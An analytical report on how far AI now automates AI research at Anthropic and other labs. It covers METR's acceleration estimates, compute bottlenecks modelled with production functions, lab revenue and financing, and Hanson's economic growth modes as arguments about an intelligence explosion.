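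The comparison between the two models is more informative, because both faced the same moments. With so few moments, each percentage has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points, so the improvement is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 13 points. The test also covers only small decisions with results that appeared in the same session. Deciding what a team should work on for the next three months is a different skill, and Anthropic reports that Claude is still far behind humans at choosing goals.

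### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's overall AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate appears in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published that September, which proposes that labs report how much of this work AI performs, how well humans oversee the AI agents, and how the lab divides its computing power.

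*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports an estimate that depends heavily on what "leads" means. Humans still supervised the work that Claude led. Anthropic's own models did the rating, so the estimate also depends on how well Claude can tell who was leading. It leaves out Claude's help with the other 74%, where a human was in charge but Claude may have written all the code. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor these measurements from inside the company.

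The share grew at least 26-fold in six months, but quadrupling from there would take it past 100%. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to full automation by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is about as easy to hand over as the first quarter was. There is reason to doubt this, because Anthropic says its researchers are still better at choosing problems and knowing which results to trust.

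### The other labs

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it described the model as "instrumental in creating itself." *The Recursive Loop* recounts that OpenAI had used the model to debug its own training runs, manage its deployment and diagnose failures in its evaluations. This is real work on a successor, but OpenAI's description does not indicate what share of the development work it was. The same is true of the improvements that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has found. Google DeepMind and the Chinese labs seem to have published no figures comparable to Anthropic's 26%.

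In January 2026, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, complained in *When AI Builds AI* that the public evidence depends almost entirely on companies' "patchy, voluntary releases". In October, Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, still called an account of how OpenAI, Anthropic and others are working towards self-improving AI "a rare look". A lab that had automated more of its research than Anthropic could easily have kept that secret.

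### Amdahl's law

If a research project takes 100 days and AI makes 90 days of the work instantaneous, the rest still takes 10 days at human speed, so the whole project becomes ten times as fast. The parts of a process that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole can get, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

By the same arithmetic, if the 26% figure were a share of working time, and Claude did that share instantly while everything else stayed at human speed, Anthropic's research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from Claude's help with work that humans lead.

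Anthropic says it has already run into Amdahl's law in code review. Engineers used to write code about as fast as their colleagues could read it. If they now merge eight times as much, and people review each line as carefully as before, review takes eight times as many hours. In this case, the human part of the work may grow as the automated part gets faster, rather than staying at 10 days.

Anthropic also uses Claude to check every proposed code change for bugs and security flaws before it can enter the codebase. When Anthropic tried this reviewer on old code, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Good engineers had missed all of these bugs, so catching a third is impressive. But the reviewer would have missed the rest, so Anthropic would be taking a risk if it stopped reviewing code in other ways.

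Research judgement is harder to automate. Anthropic's staff now have far more ideas than the company can pursue, and someone has to choose among them. Anthropic argues that this need not slow research much, because ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, arrive years apart, and most other progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If setting directions is only 5% of the work, automating the rest could speed up research at most twentyfold.

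That argument seems right but incomplete. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of research into a year, so a project could get very far while humans still made the main decisions. But the work done in 5% of the hours can have much more than 5% of the influence on the result. If Claude makes ideas easy to carry out and people choose them hastily to keep up, the lab will carry out more bad ideas.

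### Whether progress has sped up

If AI is speeding up research, Anthropic's models should be improving faster than they used to. In August 2026 Anthropic's position was that they were. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported from the company's Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that a private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below a doubling, and Anthropic added that the pace might plausibly have more than doubled. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

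METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying the question for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models.

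METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number. METR compared how fast the index had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025. Its estimates depend a good deal on the method:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
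| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

Bot Mutiny relays two possible reasons why the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers. Anthropic's scores for its earlier models may have been too low, which would make its later acceleration look greater than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

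METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR thinks that other causes mattered more in late 2025. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

That matters because extra compute was the obvious alternative explanation. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the large jump that came with Mythos Preview, suggested that the model might simply have been bigger than the trend would predict, in which case the pace would fall back once compute returned to normal. The released models alone still allow this explanation. According to Mowshowitz, they are compatible with a single jump at Mythos and no other change, but the models that Anthropic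 had not released when METR measured them are not.

Outsiders cannot fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep out information that might help other developers. The published index covers well-specified tasks with clear answers, which are the tasks that AI research agents are best at. The index could therefore rise twice as fast without a comparable improvement in the judgement that Anthropic's researchers still have to supply.

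The length of tasks that AI models can complete, which METR tracks as time horizons, now doubles about every four months instead of every seven, according to Anthropic. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, contrasts the faster growth since 2024 with earlier years. Claude wrote hardly any of Anthropic's code until 2025, so research automation can't have started this acceleration. The analysis links it to reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, and predicts slower growth once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets.

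Anthropic's own examples also show no speed-up. The length of task its best model could complete rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later, and to 12 hours a year after that. The gain was 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second, when Claude was doing much more of the work, though three models are too few to show a slowdown. By spring 2026 the measure was also close to its limit. METR could say only that Mythos Preview managed at least 16 hours, so time horizons are little use for measuring progress since then.

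### From faster research to a closed loop

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment at Anthropic. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that doubling progress is a bigger change than it sounds, because the researchers themselves have to speed up by much more than double.

Capabilities depend on both training compute and software. If each had contributed half of past progress and compute kept growing at its old rate, software would have to improve three times as fast for capabilities to improve twice as fast. Cotra puts the required software speedup at 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would have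 to work 4 to 9 times as fast. Working faster also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the required speedup to perhaps 10 times after several months.

A speed-up of 10 in this sense is as if everyone at Anthropic lived through ten days for each day that passed outside, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers. Cotra notes that the company's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 from its internal models. The closeness of the two figures offers limited reassurance, because such self-reports have a poor record and the 10 depends heavily on rough assumptions. Redwood Research guesses in its post that a fivefold speed-up of labour would be enough to double overall progress.

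Anthropic has a formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". To meet it, capabilities must improve at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause. Cotra quotes Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, as saying that the company "may imminently meet" this threshold, and thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's mid-July models may plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

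Part of the loop in which AI helps build better AI is running inside one project, Anthropic. Claude writes nearly all of Anthropic's code, runs many of its experiments and helps build the next Claude, which then does more of the research. Most people who follow this closely had expected less automation by now. Mowshowitz mentions that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

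People still choose the problems and decide which results to believe, so the research is not fully automated. It is also too early to tell whether the gains compound. An intelligence explosion requires the pace of progress to keep rising, but METR's main estimate compares the average pace in two periods. The estimate would be much the same if the pace had doubled and stayed there as if it were in the first year of a continuing climb. Cotra argues that even maintaining the doubled pace takes more and more help from AI, because ideas get harder to find while the human workforce grows only at its old rate. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

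Anthropic also kept adding computing power and staff throughout this period, so its record shows how fast a lab can progress when AI does much of the work and its resources are also growing. The software-only explosion that Forethought describes would have to continue on a fixed stock of chips, which no lab has tried.

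## What a project needs from outside: chips, experiments, money and customers

A lab whose chip supply stopped growing could still run more AI researchers by making their software more efficient. But those researchers would have to test their ideas on the same chips as before, and if research needs experiments as much as it needs thought, most of them would soon be waiting to run experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this the best objection to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. It also affects how self-sufficient a project could be, because a lab that always needs more chips also needs the companies that make them, the investors who pay for them and the customers whose money repays the investors.

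### Thinking and experimenting

Economists study such problems with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. Let $L$ be research labour, whether human or AI, let $K$ be the computing power available for experiments, and let $Y$ be the pace of software progress. All three equal 1 today. Then

$$Y = [0.5 L^p + 0.5 K^p]^{1/p}$$

The number $p$ describes how well one input can replace the other. Suppose $K$ stays at 1. If $p$ is -1, the formula simplifies to $Y = 2/(1 + 1/L)$, so unlimited labour can at most double the pace. If $p$ is 0.5, the pace can grow without limit as labour increases, and a hundredfold increase in labour multiplies it by $(0.5 \times 10 + 0.5)^2$, or about 30.

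Economists often report the elasticity of substitution, $1/(1-p)$, instead of $p$. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, the elasticity is the percentage by which a lab would raise its ratio of compute to labour to keep output the same at the lowest cost. The two inputs can largely replace each other when the elasticity is above 1, but when it is below 1 they are complements, and the scarcer one limits output.

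| $p$ | Elasticity | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| -1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| -0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| -0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 | 30 | about 250,000 | none |

At $p = 0$ the formula becomes the square root of $L \times K$, the form Cotra assumed when she estimated how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working.

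A lab capped at six times today's research effort would eventually slow down again, because ideas keep getting harder to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that when the elasticity is below 1, an explosion on a fixed stock of chips requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. If ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. When the elasticity is above 1, the outcome depends on $r$, the returns to software research.

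According to Forethought, estimates of $p$ from the wider economy range from about -1.2 to -0.15. Epoch AI used a figure of -0.4 from American manufacturing to argue that a software explosion would fizzle out before efficiency rose tenfold.

### What lab budgets suggest

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from AI labs' spending. Chips have become far cheaper relative to researchers, and the amount of compute that labs bought in response should show how readily they can substitute one for the other. The dataset has 27 observations from between 2014 and 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or the Chinese lab DeepSeek. It combines headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and estimates of each lab's compute use.

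The analysis gave two contradictory answers. With experiments measured by raw computing power, the elasticity is 2.58, which means that thinking can easily replace compute. As chips got cheaper, labs bought so much more computing power that its share of their research costs rose. Cost-conscious firms do that only if the cheaper input can substitute for the more expensive one.

The other version counts "near-frontier experiments", meaning test runs about as large as the lab's biggest training runs. Those runs have grown so much that each experiment has become more expensive, even though computing power has become cheaper. The price of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet labs spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, which suggests that labs could not do without them. The estimated elasticity in this version is -0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but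 the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. Their weakest data are on research compute, because labs don't publish it. Based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every lab in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every lab and year, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. In effect, that regression only measures how headcount moved with wages and chip prices after accounting for training compute.

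The assumed ratio itself looks doubtful. News reports collected by Epoch AI list $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research at OpenAI in 2024, but much of the spending labeled as training went to experiments. Epoch AI estimates that the final training runs of released models took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year.

The higher estimate isn't robust either. It falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of compute differently. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but 0.89 is below the critical threshold of 1, while the original estimate is above it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu both worked on, calls the 2025 findings "inconclusive".

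### Getting more out of the same chips

Forethought's main reply is that a fixed number of chips can run a growing number of experiments. If an AI makes training twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The number of experiments then grows along with the number of researchers.

A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, and that their number stays the same because the frontier moves too. Forethought points out that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero. It is weaker evidence that progress would continue if the largest runs stopped growing, because they grew throughout that period.

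Some improvements may need that growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better training algorithms made small models 1.5 times as efficient each year and frontier models 2.5 times as efficient. Josephson, writing for Epoch AI about fast-takeoff scenarios, also identifies a key disagreement over whether improvements carry over from small models to large ones. An AI that could test ideas only on small models might miss the best ideas or adopt some that fail in large models.

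Labs can learn a lot from small experiments, but to escape the bottleneck, the AI would have to keep getting better at learning from them. If an experiment a thousandth of the full size were always just as informative, a lab could run a thousand times as many experiments, but the elasticity would stay the same. Whitfill and Wu note that such a fixed reduction in experiment size doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion.

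It could also choose its experiments better and stop the unpromising ones early. Economists' estimates mostly describe what happens when a firm hires more workers of the same kind, whereas AIs doing research would also become smarter and faster. Forethought mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee.

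Forethought adds that the economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas a software explosion would raise it by many orders of magnitude. It also finds the implied ceilings hard to believe. With $p$ at -0.4, trillions of superintelligent researchers could make progress only about six times as fast as today. That does seem too low given how many parts of a lab's work they could optimise, but nobody has experience with such researchers, and some parts have little room for improvement. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can get at most twice as fast.

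Forethought's best guess is that $p$ lies between -0.2 and 0. Within this range, the bottleneck makes little difference at first. A hundredfold increase in labour raises the pace 6-fold if $p = -0.2$ and 10-fold if $p = 0$, but a millionfold increase raises it 24-fold and 1,000-fold respectively. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that effective compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

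In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for running AI coders had risen 100-fold in six months. This is a small piece of evidence that extra thinking is still worth the compute, since OpenAI presumably would not have moved chips to AI coders if it lacked only experiments. However, the share can't have been above 1% before the increase, so this may only show that the first few percent of research compute were worth giving to AI coders.

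Cunningham and colleagues ask what a better model adds to a lab's research effort, which avoids having to choose a value for $p$. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. From past data, they estimate that returns to research are about 1 and that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capabilities, defined as the exponential of the index, by about 6.5%. Progress would then accelerate on fixed inputs if each extra point made research at least 15% more productive, since 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15.

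Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If Anthropic's staff became four times as productive over that range, as the median respondent to its survey said, each point raised productivity by about 9%. This suggests that the loop wasn't yet strong enough to accelerate without more chips or people. But 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each of those would have raised productivity by 19%.

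The more a project depends on experiments, the more power its chip suppliers have. If thinking can replace most experiments, the project could go very far with the chips it already has. Otherwise, it has to keep getting more from other companies.

### One company in 2027

*AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is the best-known detailed scenario in which one company reaches superintelligence first. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, automates its own research and has a superintelligence by the end of 2027. In September 2027, it runs 300,000 copies of an AI researcher that think 50 times as fast as humans, but algorithms improve only about 50 times as fast as they would without AI, because the company is short of compute for experiments.

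Money is much less of a problem for OpenBrain. It raises the capital it needs and puts its fast-growing revenue into more chips. In a supporting forecast by the research company FutureSearch, the leading lab, modelled on OpenAI, earns $100 billion a year by mid-2027. Most of that comes from AI agents that do the work of employees for up to $20,000 a month. Rivals are less than a year behind, and OpenBrain often keeps its best models for its own research.

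Hamish Low replied in May 2025 with *AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm*. Low argues that a lab spending hundreds of billions of dollars on chips would have to keep returning to its investors for more money. This would take up executives' time and let outsiders see what the company was doing. Sam Altman's return to OpenAI after its board dismissed him in 2023 depended on Microsoft's support, so outside partners can matter even when the board is weak.

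Low expects computing power to be harder to get than money. A lab could build its own data centres and rely less on Microsoft, but it would then need someone like SoftBank to invest, Oracle to supply servers and TSMC to make chips. Any of these companies could influence what the lab develops and releases.

Low's third argument is about customers. ByteDance's revenue grew from $1 billion to $100 billion in six years because an extra user of its apps costs it very little, whereas every chatbot answer uses computing power. Competition would also push the price of AI agents far below $20,000 a month, so Low expects labs to need many other firms to fit their models into existing businesses. Selling through those firms would take chips away from research and slow self-improvement.

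Low concedes that these limits increasingly fail once superintelligence exists, so the argument is about the period before then. Even for that period, it supports less than its title suggests, because investors, chip makers and customers can delay a lab or bargain with it without making any of the improvements that turn its AI into a superintelligence.

### Revenue and losses in 2026

Low's doubts about revenue now look mistaken in Anthropic's case. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that the company took in $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports $16.95 billion for the third quarter, over 12 times as much as a year earlier. At that rate Anthropic takes in about $68 billion a year. To reach $100 billion by mid-2027, the annual rate would have to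 grow another 47%, about as much as it grew between the second and third quarters.

The doubts seem better founded for OpenAI, the company Low had in mind. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) puts its revenue at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI disputes that its growth has stalled.

Low was also right that prices would fall. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has dropped 5- to 13-fold a year since 2023, partly because of competition. But Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that usage has grown even faster than costs have fallen. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by the amount of text its models process. This fits Low's picture of many firms building on the models, though customers may also pay this way for Anthropic's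 own tools.

High revenue has not made the labs independent of investors. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, when it spent $5 billion on short-term compute. Anthropic has also committed to $895.4 billion of compute spending, about 13 times its current annual revenue. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, 2026) reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of third-quarter revenue, so OpenAI spent about two dollars for every dollar of revenue.

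A lab in that position depends on market sentiment, which worsened in the autumn. *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that an index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) lists financing and doubtful returns on AI spending among investors' worries. If those worries last, labs will have to pay more to borrow or offer investors larger stakes.

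### Who lends the money and owns the chips

Investors had been very willing to lend before then. Lenders have put up nearly $50 billion for an expansion that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year (Epoch AI, *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, 2026).

About $34.5 billion of this pays for Google's AI chips. A company created for the deal borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, guarantees $30 billion of the debt. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the guaranteed debt but wanted 8.5% on the part that has no guarantee and gets repaid last. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, which Anthropic uses through a company called Fluidstack. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack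 stops paying rent.

In August, before shares fell, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. That conclusion relies on large companies like Google and Broadcom being able to back the debt. The cloud companies' own finances are getting tighter. In June, Epoch AI projected in *The finances of AI* that in the third quarter the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations.

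The deal strongly supports Low's point about partners. Google competes with Anthropic in AI, but it also supplies Anthropic's chips and guarantees rent on the data centres that house them. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX, which also has an AI lab, rents computing capacity to both Anthropic and Google. Five large cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

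This dependence gives partners leverage, but mainly over whether they get paid. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. The terms Epoch AI describes don't give Broadcom or the lenders a say in what Anthropic trains. There is clearer support for Low's expectation that fundraising would let outsiders look in. Anthropic published a 421-page filing to sell shares, and in an amended version it warned that it might soon meet its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress.

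Some of the strongest resistance has come from people who have no contract with a lab. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

A lab can still greatly increase its compute without waiting for the world's chip supply to grow. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the top five developers together probably used less than half. With enough money, one of them could outbid other users and get several times its current share.

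### Research or customers

Serving customers takes a large share of a lab's computing power. According to reports on its 2024 spending, OpenAI used about 31% of its computing power for inference, which means running finished models, mostly for users. Epoch AI puts the share at about 40% for 2025. Anthropic had a similar split that year, with $4.1 billion for research and development and $2.7 billion for inference, according to figures Epoch AI took from news reports of the company's projections.

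Pressure from customers has probably increased since then. Axios reported in April 2026 that Anthropic did not have enough server capacity for its paying customers. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Low was therefore right that customers would compete with research for chips.

But customers also pay for research. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If 40% of that still went to inference, about $4 billion of inference brought in $17 billion of revenue, far more than the $6 billion spent on the rest of the compute. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate feedback loop, in which better models earn more money, which buys more chips, which help produce better models. Low mentions only how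 this loop could slow a lab down, but it seems to have sped Anthropic up.

If a lab uses 40% of its compute to serve customers, cutting them off and moving all of that compute to research, as OpenBrain partly does, would increase its research compute by two-thirds. The gain would be smaller because some of the capacity is with cloud partners, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a developer may not be able to reassign it. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. At those rates, a lab would get the same two-thirds increase in four to six months without giving up its revenue.

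A lab would therefore have good reason to keep selling until its AI could improve very quickly on the chips it already had. Outsiders would then have little time to act. Eth and Davidson guess that software efficiency would double every month or two once AI did all the research. Anthropic's new Google chips arrive in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, so a halt in deliveries would take months to have much effect. A company that rents servers to a lab could stop it much sooner by switching them off, but would have to know what was happening inside the lab and be willing to break a contract worth billions. Much of Google DeepMind's computing doesn't depend on an outside provider, because its parent company designs its own AI chips and owns data centres, although Google still needs other companies to manufacture new chips.

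## Growth that runs through the whole economy

Anthropic gets its chips, loans and customers from other organisations, and many of its methods came from universities and rival labs. Some people conclude that superintelligence would not come from any single project. They argue that AI gets better because chip makers, investors, researchers and customers all contribute more each year, and that no lab contributes enough to sustain progress by itself.

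### How much each input contributes

At the rates Genewein and colleagues estimate, five years of better chips (1.5-fold a year) multiply effective compute by 7.6, higher spending (2.5-fold a year) by 98, and better algorithms (3-fold a year) by 243. Together they multiply it by about 11 each year and about 180,000 over five years.

A project that couldn't get any more chips would have only the 243-fold growth. At that rate, it would need 11 years to match the growth that all three inputs deliver in five. It would probably lose a race against labs that could still buy chips, but the six-year delay wouldn't stop it from reaching the same level.

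The figure of 243 may be too high for one project. The whole field produced the threefold yearly gain, mostly through many small changes that add up, and an isolated project would have to find all of them itself. Researchers also had more computing power for experiments every year. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett point out in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that, among various software fields, AI has had both the fastest software progress and the fastest growth in experimental computing power, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that algorithms would improve more slowly on a fixed stock of chips, though it could be a coincidence. But humans did nearly all the research that produced these gains, and a project whose AI did the research might go much faster.

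Published estimates of the yearly gain from algorithms also vary widely. Small differences in the yearly rate become very large after five years:

| Basis of the estimate | Gain per year | Algorithms alone, five years | With more and better chips, five years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small models, as cited by Cunningham and colleagues | 1.5 | 8 | 5,600 |
| Image recognition | 3 | 243 | 180,000 |
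| Eth and Davidson's figure for early 2025 | 4 | 1,024 | 760,000 |
| Many benchmarks combined | 6 | 7,776 | 5.8 million |

A project without new chips would need 30 years to reach the 180,000-fold gain at the lowest rate and less than seven years at the highest.

The other two rates could change as well. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* finds that compute, investment and energy supply can keep growing until 2030. The most credible reasons it gives for why the trend might break include a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and substantial automation of AI research. Shortages or a loss of confidence would slow a project's supply of outside resources, whereas automated research would speed up its own work.

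### Three feedback loops

These growth rates come from a period when people did most of the work. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes three feedback loops that could speed up growth once AI does the work instead.

One lab with enough chips can run the software loop by itself, and each cycle takes weeks or months. The loop ends when the software is about as good as those chips allow.

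In the chip design loop, AI designs better chips and better ways of making them, and the new chips run more AI. The lab now needs a chip designer such as NVIDIA, a manufacturer such as TSMC and the firms that supply the manufacturer's machines. A cycle usually takes more than a year, because a new design has no effect until a factory mass-produces it, and the chips already in data centres don't improve. But $r$ has been far above 1 for chips, so this loop might accelerate even if $r$ for software is below 1. The loop would end when chips approached the minimum energy a calculation can use.

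In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, along with the power stations, mines and robot factories that these need. Large parts of industry in many countries would have to take part, and a new chip factory takes years to build. Even without new ideas, output grows exponentially if twice as many robots and factories can build twice as many new ones each year. Better technology makes it grow faster. Energy would eventually limit this growth, but that limit is very distant. AI data centres that used 100 gigawatts would consume power equal to about a millionth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface.

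Forethought estimates that effective compute could grow by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before physical limits stopped it. The five-year gain of 180,000 times is a little over five orders of magnitude.

Genewein and colleagues expect physical work such as chip manufacturing to dampen self-improvement, because nobody can speed up that work arbitrarily. If the software loop alone can take a project from AGI to superintelligence, it could do so before the first AI-designed factory opens. The two wider loops matter most if software progress slows early, for example because researchers run short of chips for experiments. Progress toward superintelligence would then depend on how quickly suppliers around the world could deliver, and it would be easy to notice.

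### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's expectation that the whole economy will speed up comes from economic history. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over the past two million years. He found that a few long periods of steady exponential growth describe the data well, with each period much faster than the one before. His preferred model has three:

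| Growth mode | Became dominant | Output doubles every | Speed compared with the previous mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | AD 2020 | 6.3 years | 144 times |

The date for industry looks odd because the model treats the industrial revolution as a slow transition that was still under way. The actual economy was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote.

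If another mode follows and is faster by a similar factor, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this a "remarkably precise estimate", but the precision depends on the choice of model. He also tried a sum of four exponential curves, which fitted the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% rather than 1.7%. That model gives doubling times for the next mode of anywhere from 18 days to four years. Using only data up to 1900, it predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, closer to the actual 37-fold than the preferred model's prediction of 22-fold. In a later abstract of the paper, Hanson wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" such a fast new mode.

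According to Hanson, some part of the economy is always growing faster than the rest, and it almost always slows down as it reaches limits set by the size of the whole economy. Very rarely, it changes the economy so much that everything starts growing at its speed, which begins a new growth mode. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* gives the example of an AI-automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. It would add about 5 percentage points to yearly growth by the time it made up a tenth of the economy, and about 10 points a year or two later. A new mode therefore begins in a small sector, but the growth data don't show whether that sector would consist of one company or ten thousand.

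Hanson also has a reason based on economic growth to expect superintelligence to come from the wider AI ecosystem, independent of his view that intelligence consists of many separate skills. In a 2023 post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he wrote that growth has been steady because innovations are "typically tiny compared to the world economy". He still expected that at some point in the next few centuries, after a transition of about ten years, the economy would double every few months or faster. He thought AI would be the most likely cause.

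The main weakness of the forecast is that it extrapolates from very few cases. World output has gone through only two transitions between modes, and Hanson gets a third comparison by treating the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode. His data are also poor, with just two population estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC. Another commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* objects that Hanson, like nearly everyone else in this literature, has no explicit statistical model of the errors, which makes it hard to test whether growth came in steps. Doubt about the steps is no reason to expect a calm future, because smoothly accelerating growth would also point towards a singularity. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* adds that it is unclear whether to focus on the acceleration over thousands of years or on recent stagnant growth.

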